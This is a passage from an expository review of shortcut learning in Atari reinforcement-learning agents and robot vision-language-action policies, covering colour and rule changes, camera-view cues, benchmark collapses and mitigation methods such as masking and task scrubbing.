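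| Covering the cue during training raises scores in new levels | Access to the cue makes agents generalise worse | The cue may merely distract agents in new levels |
| Hiding the cue from a trained agent lowers its score | The agent depends on the cue being there | The picture looks unfamiliar |
| Altering the game to break the link between cue and task lowers the score | The agent depends on that link | The new combination may confuse the agent, unless its actions match the cue |

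Atrey and colleagues recommend using saliency maps to explore ideas, not to explain behaviour. Song and colleagues used them this way. They suspected from a saliency map that agents relied on the timer, then tested this with training experiments. In Pong, the maps gave no more reason to suspect that the agent relied on the opponent than on the ball, and the idea that it relied on the opponent came from reading a decision tree.

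### Changing colours in Atari games

The code of the original Atari games isn't public, so the HackAtari software changes them by overwriting values in the console's memory. In Freeway, where a chicken has to cross a busy road, ten memory cells hold the cars' colours, and setting them to zero turns every car black. Delfosse, Blüml and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*, used this method to test agents on 32 variations of 17 games.

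The agents had trained only on the original games, for 200 million frames each. The study covers several algorithms, including PPO and the older DQN, which learns to predict the return from each action. IMPALA here refers to both a training method and the network its designers used with it. For comparison, some PPO agents received only masks showing where the objects were, without their colours.

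Five of the variations change nothing but colours. The numbers are average scores in the original game and after the change, with the most extreme results left out of the average:

| Colour change | DQN | PPO | IMPALA | PPO with colourless masks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boxing: player turns red | 92 → −2 | 99 → −1 | 94 → −3 | 96 → 96 |
| Breakout: paddle and ball turn red | 123 → 4 | 391 → 4 | 303 → 76 | 259 → 256 |
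| Breakout: all bricks turn red | 123 → 144 | 391 → 413 | 303 → 247 | 259 → 278 |
| Freeway: all cars turn black | 27 → 10 | 31 → 25 | 33 → 28 | 33 → 33 |
| River Raid: new colours | 14,030 → 439 | 16,186 → 368 | 17,421 → 721 | 7,958 → 7,850 |

The agents given colourless masks scored about the same after every change, which is good evidence that the games had not become harder. The other agents often failed completely. In River Raid, they scored below the roughly 1,476 points that a random player gets with the new colours. But changing the bricks' colour made little difference in Breakout, so agents can depend on the appearance of some objects and not others.

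As with the black backgrounds in KAGE-Bench, these failures don't prove that the agents had used colour as a cue for the right action. The boxer, for instance, was the same colour throughout training.

Visibility may also be part of the problem, since a red boxer may stand out less from the ring in the grey images that most of the pixel-based agents receive. But it doesn't explain the drop in Freeway. In the 2024 *HackAtari* experiments, the score of PPO agents trained on the original game fell from 31.4 to 24.6 when the cars turned black, while agents trained with black cars scored 32.7.

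### Simplifying the rules

Most of the other variations change how a game works. Delfosse and colleagues call most of their variations simplifications because people should find them no harder than the original games. To test this, they recruited players online and kept the results of 128 of them. Each person practised one of 15 games for 10 to 15 minutes, played it for another 15 minutes, and then played a changed version for 15 minutes.

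| Rule change | DQN | PPO | IMPALA | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong: opponent stops after returning the ball | 19 → −15 | 18 → −15 | 9 → 6 | −15 → −12 |
| Freeway: all cars stand still | 27 → 0 | 31 → 8 | 33 → 35 | 18 → 36 |
| Frostbite: ice floes line up and stay still | 5,431 → 198 | 301 → 9 | 281 → 0 | 1,373 → 7,540 |
| Kangaroo: no monkeys or coconuts | 9,669 → 19 | 13,525 → 0 | 6,244 → 0 | 460 → 2,431 |
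| Seaquest: no enemies | 5,916 → 268 | 1,836 → 0 | 951 → 0 | 2,626 → 12,192 |
| Ms. Pac-Man: different maze | 4,232 → 602 | 7,225 → 357 | 3,652 → 631 | 997 → 674 |

People's average scores rose in 13 of the 15 games, including the two with colour changes, Boxing and Breakout. They fell slightly in Bank Heist and by about a third in Ms. Pac-Man. These averages are imprecise because only eight or nine people played each game. Everyone played the changed version last, so practice may also have raised the scores.

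People started from a much lower level than the agents in most games. In Pong, they still lost by 12 points after the change, only slightly better than the DQN and PPO agents, which lost by 15. The comparison therefore shows how well players adapt rather than how well they play. The agents had far more experience of the original games, having trained for 200 million frames, or about 926 hours at the console's 60 frames per second.

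Delfosse and colleagues conclude that the agents consistently rely on shortcuts, whatever the algorithm. They argue that earlier tests often made games harder, so a lower score could reflect the added difficulty. They attribute an agent's failure to flawed reasoning if the change to the game is easy for people.

This argument is strongest for Pong, where other experiments had already identified the cue. In the other games, a change that is simple for people can still put an agent in a situation unlike anything in its training. A person knows it is safe to walk around a stationary car, but an agent trained only with cars that soon move out of the way may have learned to wait for them. That rule would fail when the cars stop, but the failure would not show that the agent had ignored the cars or relied on an irrelevant part of the picture.

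Removing dangers can also remove the rewards an agent has learned to collect. In Kangaroo, a mother kangaroo is supposed to climb to her captured joey, but punching monkeys earns more points. An agent that has learned to punch monkeys scores nothing when the monkeys are removed. This is a problem with the reward, which favours something other than the game's stated aim.

The 2024 experiments support this distinction. PPO agents trained on Kangaroo without monkeys or coconuts also scored zero, as did agents trained on Donkey Kong without barrels. A zero score in the simplified Kangaroo therefore doesn't show that a policy trained on the original game relied on a shortcut. In Ms. Pac-Man, by contrast, agents' scores fell from 2,312 to 456 in a different maze, while agents trained on that maze scored 2,228. The first group had probably memorised a route, which is overfitting to a layout rather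 than to a visual cue.

Not every agent failed. IMPALA did slightly better in Freeway when the cars stopped, and it still beat the stationary Pong opponent. In Star Gunner, a shooting game, making the flying enemies stationary raised its score from 166,881 to 878,106. Delfosse and colleagues suggest that an agent's ability to adapt depends more on its architecture than on its learning algorithm. The IMPALA results support this only weakly, because, according to the appendix, the PPO agents also used an IMPALA-style network, and they lost to the same Pong opponent by 15 points.

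The SCoBots had the smallest average drop of any agents in the study, partly because their starting scores were low. For instance, they scored zero in the original Kangaroo, so removing the monkeys could not lower their score. Their improvement in Freeway from 30 to 41 when the cars stopped is better evidence that they could adapt.

The 2025 study tested agents trained separately on each Atari game, most of them with small networks, although its title refers to deep reinforcement-learning agents in general. Vision-language models that play games or operate computer screens are first trained on a broad range of images and text. They could still learn to follow a clock or another player, but the Atari scores don't show how often they do.

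## Robot policies that follow the camera view instead of the instruction

Shortcuts also occur in large robot policies that receive written instructions as well as images. Xing and colleagues told three robot policies to put a spoon on a towel, and all three consistently picked up a can of Coke instead. The policies had learned from Open X-Embodiment (OXE), a pool of robot recordings from many datasets. The spoon task comes from one of these datasets, Bridge, and the can task occurs only in another, RT-1. Something in the picture apparently led the policies to perform an RT-1 task, but the demonstration doesn't show what, because the two datasets differ in many ways.

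Xing and colleagues isolated the effect of camera view in a test with a physical robot arm. They took π0, a VLA already trained on large robot datasets, and trained it further on two tasks. They recorded 20 demonstrations of putting a tissue bag on a plate, all from a camera on the left, and 20 of putting a snack bag on the plate, all from a camera on the right. Both bags were on the table every time. When they swapped the cameras, the robot often did the task that had been paired with the camera view instead of the one in the instruction.

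People watched videos of the crossed trials and gave each a score of 1 for a clear shortcut, 0.5 for an unclear case and 0 for an attempt at the instructed task. The average was 0.6, and the robot succeeded in 20% of trials. These figures are rough, since there were only 10 trials per condition. In a similar experiment, a banana was always paired with the left camera and a yellow tablecloth, and a watermelon with the right camera and a bare table. The average score was 0.8, perhaps because two visual cues indicated the same task.

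### Narrow datasets that are far apart

Xing and colleagues attribute these failures to how researchers build large robot datasets. A laboratory usually records a few tasks in a few places with cameras that rarely move. Pooling recordings from many laboratories adds variety, but each task still appears in the surroundings where one laboratory recorded it.

OXE contains over a million episodes, but most of the 27 OXE datasets examined have fewer than ten distinct tasks. Only 165 of the 182,158 total tasks occur in more than one dataset, and only 13 of the 351 possible pairs of datasets (3.7%) have any task in common.

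To measure visual variety, they used two pretrained networks to turn the first image of each episode into a list of numbers, scaled to length 1. They then calculated

diversity = 1 / average of e^(−t·d²),

where *d* is the distance between the lists for two images and *t* is a constant, here 20. If all the images are identical, the diversity is 1. If every pair has a squared distance of 0.1, it is about 7, and at 0.5 it is about 22,000. By this measure, even DROID, a dataset whose creators aimed for variety, is several orders of magnitude less diverse than common collections of photographs. The exponential magnifies differences, however, so this does not mean that DROID has thousands of times fewer scenes.

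The same calculation on images from different datasets measures how far apart the datasets are. Robot datasets formed separate clusters with little overlap, while the photograph collections mixed. Some robot datasets also split into clusters themselves. In one, from a Berkeley laboratory, the background changed as people moved around, and the task changed at the same times. Another contains separate scenes, each with its own tasks.

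### A formula for two datasets that do not overlap

Xing and colleagues use mutual information to connect this structure to shortcuts. Let *u* be the task and *v* the camera viewpoint. Suppose a pool draws equally from two datasets that share no tasks or viewpoints, and that task and viewpoint are independent within each dataset.

Uncertainty about the task in the pool has two parts. One bit is uncertainty about which dataset an episode comes from, and the rest is the average uncertainty within the datasets:

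H(u) = 1 + [H(u₁) + H(u₂)]/2.

The same holds for the viewpoint:

H(v) = 1 + [H(v₁) + H(v₂)]/2.

The viewpoint identifies the dataset, which is worth one bit. It says nothing further about the task, because the two are independent within a dataset, so I(u; v) = 1. Write C for the sum of the four entropies within the datasets, H(u₁) + H(u₂) + H(v₁) + H(v₂). The normalised dependence is then

2·I(u; v) / [H(u) + H(v)] = 2 / (2 + C/2) = 4 / (C + 4).

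| C | Example, with all options equally likely | Normalised dependence |
|---|---|---|
| 0 bits | One task and one viewpoint in each dataset | 1 |
| 4 bits | Two tasks and two viewpoints in each | 0.5 |
| 12 bits | Eight tasks and eight viewpoints in each | 0.25 |

When the camera viewpoint identifies the task, a policy can ignore the instruction and still do the right task every time in training. When the viewpoint leaves eight of the 16 tasks possible, a policy that ignored the instruction would choose correctly only one time in eight, so using the instruction improves its performance in training.

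But the viewpoint can still be a reliable shortcut when the normalised dependence is low. Suppose one dataset has a single task recorded from 50 viewpoints, and the other has a different task recorded from 50 other viewpoints. C is then about 11.3 bits and the normalised dependence is 0.26, although the viewpoint still identifies the task with certainty. The value is low because the mutual information stays at one bit while the denominator grows. The extra viewpoints might make the shortcut harder to learn, but the formula doesn't account for that.

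Its assumptions also hold only approximately for real data. The Berkeley dataset violates independence because its background and task change together. Real pools contain more than two datasets. With 27 equally large datasets that never overlap, the viewpoint would carry log₂ 27, or about 4.75, bits of information about the task.

Xing and colleagues also give an upper bound on the dependence between task and viewpoint when datasets partly overlap. The bound falls to zero when both datasets contain the same tasks and viewpoints, but it does not hold in general. Suppose two laboratories each record tasks A and B with a left and a right camera, choosing task and camera independently. The first uses the left camera in 90% of its episodes and records task A in 90%, while the second does each in 10%. If they pool equal numbers of episodes, 82% of the left-camera episodes show task A, and the normalised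 dependence is 0.32 although the bound is zero. Overlap removes the dependence only if the laboratories use the shared tasks or viewpoints in the same proportions.

The distance between datasets could also explain why a policy relies on the camera view when the words predict the task just as well. In OXE, the instructions from different datasets are closer together than the images are. Xing and colleagues show that, for a linear policy that starts with zero weights, the first update to each weight is proportional to the distance between two datasets on that weight's input. This is the same effect as with the cart and its gauge, where larger numbers made an equally reliable input more influential.

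### Changing the viewpoints one step at a time

To test their account, Xing and colleagues used LIBERO, a set of simulated tasks for a robot arm. In their ten tasks, the robot has to put a bowl on a plate, and the bowl starts in different places. They built two training datasets, each with its own bowl positions and range of camera angles, and tested the policies on bowl positions from one dataset with camera angles from the other. They trained MiniVLA, π0 and Diffusion Policy. Diffusion Policy receives images but no instruction.

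When the ranges of angles were narrow and far apart, each policy relied completely on the shortcut and never succeeded in the crossed test. Widening the ranges or moving them closer together reduced this reliance, and eventually each policy succeeded in some episodes. Adding bowl positions also helped the two policies that received instructions, but not Diffusion Policy.

The experiments indicate the direction of the effect but not its typical size, because the researchers chose angles near the point where each policy's behaviour changed. They also removed a second bowl that is normally in these scenes, so a robot could find the remaining bowl without understanding the instruction. These policies were therefore also failing to use the bowl's visible position.

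When Xing and colleagues increased the number of viewpoints from 2 to 10, giving each task its own, MiniVLA's success in the crossed test fell to zero. If the ten tasks were at first divided equally between the two viewpoints, the normalised dependence between task and viewpoint rose from 0.46 to 1.

Adding a shared task had the opposite effect in the experiment with the tissue and snack bags. The researchers recorded a third object from both cameras and kept each original task to one camera. The average shortcut score fell from 0.6 to 0, and success rose from 20% to 75%. If the three tasks were equally common, the normalised dependence fell only from 1 to about 0.52. A policy can therefore stop using a cue that still predicts the task fairly well, which makes the formula a poor guide to how much a policy will use a cue.

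### Different models, same recordings

Xing and colleagues mostly varied the data, whereas Gerigk and colleagues, in *When Listening Becomes Easier*, kept the data the same and varied the model. They also included two modified versions of SmolVLA, one with an older vision-language model and one in which the part that generates movements started from random weights instead of earlier robot training. The table shows average results from crossed tests in which the misleading cue was either a large difference in camera angle or the background colour.

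| Model | Succeeds, camera cue | Follows the camera cue | Succeeds, background cue | Follows the background cue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmolVLA | 10% | 0% | 5% | 0% |
| SmolVLA without earlier robot training | 4% | 17% | 0% | 100% |
| SmolVLA with older vision-language model | 4% | 45% | 0% | 100% |
| MiniVLA | 0% | 100% | Not tested | Not tested |
| π0 | 0% | 99% | 0% | 100% |
| π0.5 | 0% | 100% | 0% | 100% |

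The same recordings therefore produced shortcut rates from 0% to 100%. Larger models were not necessarily less prone to the shortcut, since SmolVLA is much smaller than π0 and π0.5. A stronger vision-language model did not necessarily help either. Gerigk and colleagues gave SmolVLA Qwen2.5-VL, which had the best average benchmark results of the four vision-language models they compared, and the resulting policy often followed the camera and rarely succeeded. Four models are too few, however, to rule out a relationship between benchmark results and policy behavior.

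A policy that resisted one cue could still follow another. Both modified versions of SmolVLA followed the background every time, although they had followed the camera in fewer than half of the episodes. On a physical robot, even the standard SmolVLA followed a cue in 27.5% of crossed episodes when cup colour and background both indicated the wrong task, though it never followed cup colour alone.

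Results also varied between training runs. Gerigk and colleagues describe SmolVLA without earlier robot training as showing no shortcut behaviour with the camera cue, but it averaged 17% over three runs, with a standard deviation of 28 points. Two runs at zero and one near 50% would give roughly these figures.

These results are evidence that shortcut learning depends on the model as well as the data. If every task had appeared equally often from both cameras, the viewpoint would have been useless for choosing a task, whatever the model. When the data do allow a shortcut, the model and its earlier training affect whether the policy learns it, as in the experiments on image classifiers.

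### Measuring the shortcut inside the network

Gerigk and colleagues also looked for signs of the shortcut in the network's internal calculations. These policies represent patches of the image, pieces of text and planned movements as tokens, which are lists of numbers that each layer of the network updates. The researchers averaged the final values of the action tokens, which determine the robot's movements, and called the result *h*.

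They first calculated the average *h* for each of the two training combinations of task and viewpoint. For a crossed case, one of these averages, c_task, has the same instruction, and the other, c_cue, has the same viewpoint. The action margin is

m = (|h − c_task| − |h − c_cue|) / |c_task − c_cue|.

Suppose the two averages are 10 units apart, and in a crossed case *h* is 9 units from c_task and 3 from c_cue. The margin is (9 − 3)/10 = 0.6, so the network's plan is closer to the plan that went with the viewpoint. A negative margin means it is closer to the plan for the instructed task. The calculation uses only the first image of each episode, so the robot never has to move.

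Across 21 cases (seven models at three levels of camera difference), models with a higher action margin usually had a higher shortcut rate. The rank correlation, Kendall's tau-b, was 0.83. Without ties, this would mean that the two measures rank about 92% of pairs of cases in the same order. Each model appears three times, so the evidence is somewhat weaker than 21 independent cases would provide. The method can also only test for cues that someone already suspects.

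To find out where the cue enters the calculation, Gerigk and colleagues used attention knockout. Attention is the operation by which one token takes in information from others. In one layer at a time, they prevented the action tokens from taking in information from a particular source, such as the image or the instruction, and measured

Δm = m (normal) − m (with the source blocked).

If blocking the image lowers the margin from 0.6 to 0.2, then Δm is 0.4, and the image was moving the plan towards the cue. A negative Δm means that the blocked source was moving the plan towards the instructed task.

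In the early layers of π0, SmolVLA and the version of SmolVLA with an older vision-language model, information from the image moved the plan towards the cue. In SmolVLA, information from the instruction largely reversed this effect in later layers. In the other two models, which were more prone to shortcuts, the instruction corrected the plan only weakly or moved it further towards the cue. Resistance to a shortcut may therefore depend more on whether the instruction later outweighs the cue than on whether the network registers the cue.

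Blocking attention is a stronger test than a saliency map because it changes the calculation and measures the result in terms of a specific alternative task. But like blurring, it can put the network in a state that never occurs in normal use. Blocking the image also removes information about both the viewpoint and the bowl's location.

### High scores that collapse

Most evaluations of robot policies report only success rates. The usual LIBERO test repeats the training tasks with the same objects, instructions and surroundings, and only slightly different object positions. *LIBERO-PRO* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) changed these conditions and tested OpenVLA, π0 and π0.5. Models that had scored above 90% on the usual test fell to 0.0% in some of the new conditions.

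The collapse occurred mainly when the researchers moved objects or changed the task. The effects of changing the objects' appearance, the wording of the instructions or the surroundings varied by model. On one group of tasks, π0.5 still succeeded 38% of the time after objects had moved, compared with 0% for OpenVLA and π0. When the researchers increased the displacement gradually, OpenVLA and π0 stopped succeeding beyond 0.2 simulator units, and π0.5 beyond about 0.4.

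In a task that called for a bottle of salad dressing, Zhou and colleagues removed the bottle, and the robot still reached for the bottle's usual place and grasped at the air. When they put a can of soup there, the robot took the soup. When they replaced the instruction with "xxx", it made almost the same movements as usual.

*LIBERO-Plus* (Fei, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested ten models, changing one kind of condition at a time. The table gives success rates in percent for seven of the models.

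| Model | Original | Camera | Robot's starting pose | Wording | Light | Background | Image noise | Object layout |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | 76.5 | 1.1 | 4.1 | 26.8 | 4.4 | 25.3 | 19.3 | 31.6 |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 97.1 | 59.7 | 37.2 | 81.5 | 85.8 | 92.4 | 76.7 | 77.1 |
| OpenVLA-OFT, no wrist camera | 95.3 | 16.8 | 43.7 | 73.2 | 68.2 | 92.5 | 51.4 | 72.3 |
| π0 | 94.2 | 15.8 | 6.6 | 61.0 | 79.6 | 78.5 | 79.4 | 70.4 |
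| π0-FAST | 85.5 | 66.4 | 24.8 | 63.3 | 73.0 | 67.7 | 75.8 | 70.3 |
| UniVLA | 95.2 | 4.3 | 50.3 | 71.8 | 59.1 | 80.0 | 25.3 | 34.3 |
| WorldVLA | 79.1 | 0.3 | 30.2 | 44.2 | 29.4 | 14.5 | 12.2 | 39.4 |

With a new camera position, success ranged from 0.3% to 66.4%. Some of the changes were large, placing the camera up to twice as far away or moving it 15 to 75 degrees around the scene. Only the main camera, which films the whole scene, was moved, which probably explains why OpenVLA-OFT did much better with a second camera on the robot's wrist. With the main camera blacked out and the wrist camera still working, three models succeeded in 43% to 67% of episodes. Success was close to zero when both were blacked out, so the models were using the camera images rather than simply replaying movements.

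Newer models do better. *Beyond World-Frame Action Heads* (2026) reports 69.7% success with changed cameras and 66.0% with changed starting poses. In *RoboSeed* (2026), a model that succeeded in 96.75% of the original LIBERO episodes succeeded in 80.03% of the 10,030 altered tasks without training on them. The best comparable result in the 2025 experiments was 69.6%.

### Following a cue or merely failing

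The standard LIBERO demonstrations use a fixed camera, so policies could not have learned to use the viewpoint as a cue for what to do. The same is true of the black backgrounds in KAGE-Bench. Failures after the camera moves are therefore evidence of fragility, as are most failures under new lighting or image noise. Changing the robot's starting pose or an object's position changes the latent state as well as the image, so failures after those changes may not be purely visual.

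Removing the instruction tests whether a policy can identify the task from the scene alone. Fei and colleagues found that OpenVLA-OFT did about as well without an instruction as with one on tasks with different objects, but much worse on tasks with several stages. The scene was therefore enough to identify the tasks with different objects. This doesn't show that the model ignores instructions when it has them, because a policy that normally uses the words might rely on the scene when they are missing. A robot also has no correct response to a blank instruction or to "xxx".

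A better test is to give an instruction that conflicts with the scene. Fei and colleagues kept the scene the same but asked for a different object in it, such as tomato sauce instead of alphabet soup. The success rate fell almost to zero, and recordings showed that the robots still tended to go for the original object. This is evidence that they were following the scene, because in training the scene had indicated which object to go for.

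| Change | Typical behaviour | Conclusion it supports |
|---|---|---|
| New camera angle, lighting or noise | Success falls, by very different amounts | The policy is fragile |
| Blank or meaningless instruction | The robot often does the usual task | The scene is enough to identify the task |
| Target object removed | The robot reaches for its usual place | The reach does not require the object to be visible |
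| Different object requested in the same scene | The robot often goes for the original object | The scene outweighs the instruction |

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing Is Not Reaching*, show that a success rate of zero can be misleading. They recorded which object the gripper was at when it first closed, as well as whether the robot finished the task. After they moved objects in one group of LIBERO tasks, SmolVLA never succeeded, but it first closed its gripper on the correct object in 88.8% of episodes, so it usually found the object and failed later. In another group, it also never succeeded, and it never closed on the correct object first.

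### When the instruction overrides the camera

Fei and colleagues concluded that almost all the models they tested ignore instructions. Zhang and colleagues found that some models respond to the instruction but use it to recall a location instead of looking for the object. Suppose a robot learns to fetch butter that always stands on the left and, in a different scene, soup that always stands on the right. The researchers then show it the soup scene, where the butter is at the back, and ask for butter. A robot that follows the scene goes right, where the soup is, one that has learned "butter means left" goes left, and only one that looks for the butter goes to the back.

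Zhang and colleagues ran this test on five LIBERO tasks with six models and counted where the gripper first closed:

| Model | Episodes | Place for the scene's usual task | Requested object's usual place | Requested object | Elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 100 | 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| TurboVLA | 100 | 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| SmolVLA | 200 | 167 | 30 | 0 | 3 |
| π0-FAST | 200 | 3 | 191 | 0 | 6 |
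| π0 | 200 | 0 | 197 | 0 | 3 |
| π0.5 | 200 | 36 | 157 | 2 | 5 |

The robots went to the requested object in only 2 of 1,000 episodes. Three models mostly followed the scene, while the three π models mostly went to where the requested object had stood in training. Zhang and colleagues call this second behaviour an instruction shortcut. An object's name always predicted its location in training, so a robot could succeed without finding the object in the image. The π models would have done well on a test that checked only whether a robot's behaviour changed with the instruction.

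These results are almost the reverse of those in the camera tests by Gerigk and colleagues, where π0 followed the picture and SmolVLA did not. Here SmolVLA follows the picture, and π0 follows the words to the wrong place. The tasks and training data differ, so no single reason stands out, but whether a policy favours words or images evidently does not depend on the model alone.

In a separate test, Zhang and colleagues swapped the positions of the requested object and another object but left the instruction unchanged. π0.5 went to the requested object's old position in 121 of 200 episodes and reached the object in 42. The other five models went to the old position in 796 of 800 episodes and never went to the object.

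To find out why π0.5 sometimes succeeded, the researchers measured the attention from the tokens for an object's name to each part of the image. When an object was moved, this attention moved with it in π0.5, averaging 6.4 times the whole-image level at the new position. In the four other models they measured, the ratio was between 0.8 and 1.5. π0.5 therefore seemed to locate the object but usually still reached for the old position.

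In π0.5, the instruction can influence the robot's movements by two routes. Information from the words can pass to the image tokens, where it marks the named object, and from there to the action tokens. It can also pass directly from the words to the action tokens. Zhang and colleagues blocked each route in turn while the requested object was in a new place. They excluded cases in which the robot might have reached the object only because it was in the usual place for another task.

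| Routes available to the instruction | Episodes in which π0.5 reached the moved object |
|---|---|
| Both | 29 of 200 |
| Direct route only | 0 of 200 |
| Route through the image only | 64 of 200 |
| Neither | 4 of 200 |

The route through the image therefore helped the robot reach the object, while the direct route hindered it. With the objects in their usual places, π0.5 still reached the right one in 199 of 200 episodes without the direct route. Ordinary tests don't reveal the conflict because both routes lead the robot to the same place.

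The separation is not perfect, because the word representations that the action tokens attend to already contain information from the image, and the image may also draw the arm towards a familiar place. All of these tests used one type of arm in simulation.

Zhang and colleagues nevertheless used the effect to improve the policy without retraining it. While the policy was generating movements, they strengthened the influence of the image route and removed that of the direct route. Over ten tasks with moved objects, the share of episodes in which π0.5 reached the right object rose from 22.0% to 52.6%, and its success rate rose from 16.6% to 40.8%. The adjustment did not help with a bottle of barbecue sauce, whose name had not directed the model's attention to the right object beforehand.

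## Ways to reduce reliance on shortcuts, and how well they work

Strengthening the image route in π0.5 changed how an already trained policy used its instruction. Most remedies are applied earlier and change the training data, the image the policy receives, or how the network represents that image. Any of these can raise scores under new lighting or clutter without changing the policy's reliance on shortcuts, so each remedy also needs a crossed test.

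### Changing the data

To keep camera views from becoming linked to tasks, Xing and colleagues advise laboratories to vary factors independently within each dataset, share the most important ones between datasets and hold constant those that are hard to vary. They note that the developers of π0.5 and Gemini Robotics largely avoided OXE and used datasets in which they fixed some factors and varied others systematically. These choices are consistent with the advice but don't show whether it works, since these models differ from others in many ways.

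Recording a shared third task from both cameras removed the shortcut in the test with the tissue and snack bags. New recordings take time, so Xing and colleagues also tried creating the missing combinations from existing recordings. They used ZeroNVS, a model that redraws a scene from another viewpoint, to make a right-camera version of every left-camera image and vice versa. The average shortcut score fell from 0.6 to 0.15, and success in the crossed test rose from 20% to 55%. Real recordings of a third task did better on both measures.

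Imperfect synthetic images may explain part of the difference. After the augmentation, the tissue-bag task appears in real images from the left and synthetic images from the right, and the reverse is true of the snack-bag task. Neither the viewpoint nor the traces left by the image generator can identify the task alone, but the two together still can. To exploit this, a network would have to learn the combination, which is probably harder than recognising a viewpoint. This is a conjecture, though Xing and colleagues list such traces as an obstacle to augmenting larger datasets.

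The researchers also swapped objects between images, so that each object appeared in the other's usual scene. This reduced shortcut behaviour in simulation and on a physical robot, and the policy followed instructions better. Because it is difficult to cut objects out cleanly and fill in what was behind them, the researchers focused on shortcut behaviour rather than on whether the robot finished the task.

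Experiments in games show that an augmentation can backfire. Cherepanov and colleagues tried several methods on the eight hardest pairs in KAGE-Bench. They trained one group of PPO agents on images with random rectangles painted over them in random colours. These agents did better than ordinary PPO agents on seven of the eight pairs, but large gaps remained between training and test success. The ordinary agents were also easy to beat, because they almost never succeeded with the new appearance in the hardest pairs.

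Another group of PPO agents trained on images that were randomly cropped and then enlarged back to full size. Their training did not converge, so they never became competent players. Cherepanov and colleagues explain that an agent needs exact screen positions to judge its distance from a pit and time its jumps. If a crop 100 pixels wide is enlarged to 128, a pit 20 pixels ahead appears about 26 pixels ahead, although the right moment to jump is the same.

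Three other methods, CURL, DrQ and SVEA, also failed to converge, but the explanation is less certain because they use a different kind of learning algorithm, which reuses experience stored earlier in training. The two groups of PPO agents are a cleaner comparison, since they differed in how the researchers changed the images.

Every augmentation assumes that the property it changes doesn't affect the right action. Colour doesn't affect it in the KAGE-Bench platform game, but it does for a robot told to pick up the green cup. The KAGE-Bench results measure the gap in performance between two appearances, not how often the agent relies on a shortcut.

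### Removing everything except the objects

Covering the scoreboard in Sonic removed one known cue from the image. *Deep Reinforcement Learning via Object-Centric Attention* (Blüml, Derstroff and colleagues, 2025) introduced OCCAM, a method that instead blacks out everything in an Atari image except a box around each object. Its object masks keep the original pixels inside the boxes, while its binary masks fill every box with white. Its class masks give each type of object its own shade, and its planes put each type in a separate black-and-white image.

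They trained PPO agents on each kind of input, with three seeds per game, and tested them in the altered versions of Pong. The table gives the average margin of victory:

| Input | Original Pong | Opponent stops after returning the ball | Opponent invisible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary grey images | 21 | −4 | Not reported |
| Object masks | 21 | 20 | 21 |
| Binary masks | 21 | 11 | 21 |
| Class masks | 21 | 8 | 21 |
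| Planes | 21 | 12 | 21 |
| List of objects and positions | 21 | −21 | −21 |

All the masked images still show the opponent's paddle, because it is an object. The agents could have relied on it but apparently did so much less. Blüml and colleagues attribute this to the combination of the masks, which leave only the objects, and the convolutional network, whose small filters make it easier to use the ball when it is close to the agent's own paddle. The other two rows fit this explanation. Agents with ordinary images had the network but no masks, and agents with a list of positions received only objects but no image showing the ball and paddle close together. Both did much worse when the opponent stopped. However, the results with masks varied when the opponent stopped, with intervals from −2 to 20 for binary masks and −1 to 20 for planes.

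Masked agents also performed well after colour changes in other games. Binary masks nearly guarantee this, because a recoloured object produces the same white box as long as the software still finds it. Changes to the rules, such as different traffic in Freeway, did cause large drops in performance.

### Who decides what is relevant?

In River Raid, the player flies along a river, which OCCAM removes from the image as background. Agents trained with masks scored about as well in the original game as agents trained on ordinary images. When Blüml and colleagues changed the river's layout, scores with ordinary images fell by 15%, from 7,849 to 6,689. Scores with masks fell by between 63% and 67%, for example from 7,939 to 2,904 with object masks. The masked agents couldn't see the river and had to learn its course by playing, so removing the background made them depend more on a memorised layout.

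Blüml and colleagues describe OCCAM as task-independent, but someone still has to decide what counts as an object. Their experiments use OCAtari, existing software that finds the objects in Atari games. Robots have no equivalent list of everything that might matter, and what matters can change with the robot's instructions.

Sun, Zhuang and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Foveated Perception for Mitigating Shortcut Learning in Robotic Foundation Models*, let the mask depend on the instruction. People marked the relevant objects and the robot in recordings, and the researchers trained a small network to predict such masks from an image and an instruction. A mask gives each part of the image a relevance between 0 and 1. The robot policy still receives the complete image, but its training includes a penalty for attending to the wrong parts:

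penalty = Σᵢ (aᵢ − wᵢ)²,

where aᵢ is the share of the policy's attention on image patch *i* and wᵢ is the patch's share of the total relevance. If an image has four patches with attention shares of 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4, and only the last two are relevant, the target shares are 0, 0, 0.5 and 0.5 and the penalty is 0.1. Once training ends, the policy runs without the mask network.

In 11,152 of 20,000 training steps, the penalty pushed the weights in a direction that conflicted with learning the right movements. Sun and colleagues removed the conflicting part of the penalty's gradient in those steps. Training became unstable without this correction.

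The tests covered four robot policies on eight simulated tasks, with three to five unrelated objects added to the table. All four policies improved on every task with the extra objects. For π0.5, average success rose from 41% to 71% with the objects and from 83% to 88% without them. On a physical robot, average success over five tasks rose from 27% to 53% with distractions, which included an open cabinet door that had always been closed in training.

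These are substantial gains in robustness, but the extra objects weren't in the training scenes, so they had never been cues for what to do. Sun and colleagues did not run a crossed test, so their results don't show that the method lowers the shortcut rate. Attention also matched human-labelled masks much better, but this is weak evidence because the penalty trains the policy to match such masks.

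Controlling attention may not be enough to control behaviour. In *When Listening Becomes Easier*, Gerigk and colleagues penalised attention from the action tokens to the image. The measured influence of the instruction rose above 90% in every model they tested this way, but π0 still followed the camera cue in 68% of crossed episodes and π0.5 in 79%.

A mask also cannot hide a cue in the relevant objects themselves, such as the change in how the cup and the robot's arm look when the camera tilts. The network that predicts masks could also learn a shortcut. Its training data include LIBERO, where an object's name often predicts its location, so it might mark the butter's usual place instead of the butter. Sun and colleagues acknowledge that human labels are costly and may be biased, and that the masks may fail when relevance is ambiguous or an object is mostly hidden.

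### Making the cue harder to use

Task scrubbing, the method that Gerigk and colleagues propose, requires no one to mark relevant parts of the image. It makes the visual features a less dependable guide to the task, so that the instruction becomes easier to use. It relies on gradient reversal, and each training step works as follows:

1. The visual part of the network turns the camera images into tokens, and the method averages them.
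2. A small added classifier guesses the task from this average, without reading the instruction.
3. Ordinary gradient descent changes the classifier's weights to make its guesses better.
4. As the same gradient passes back into the visual part of the network, the method reverses its sign, so the visual weights change to make the guesses worse.
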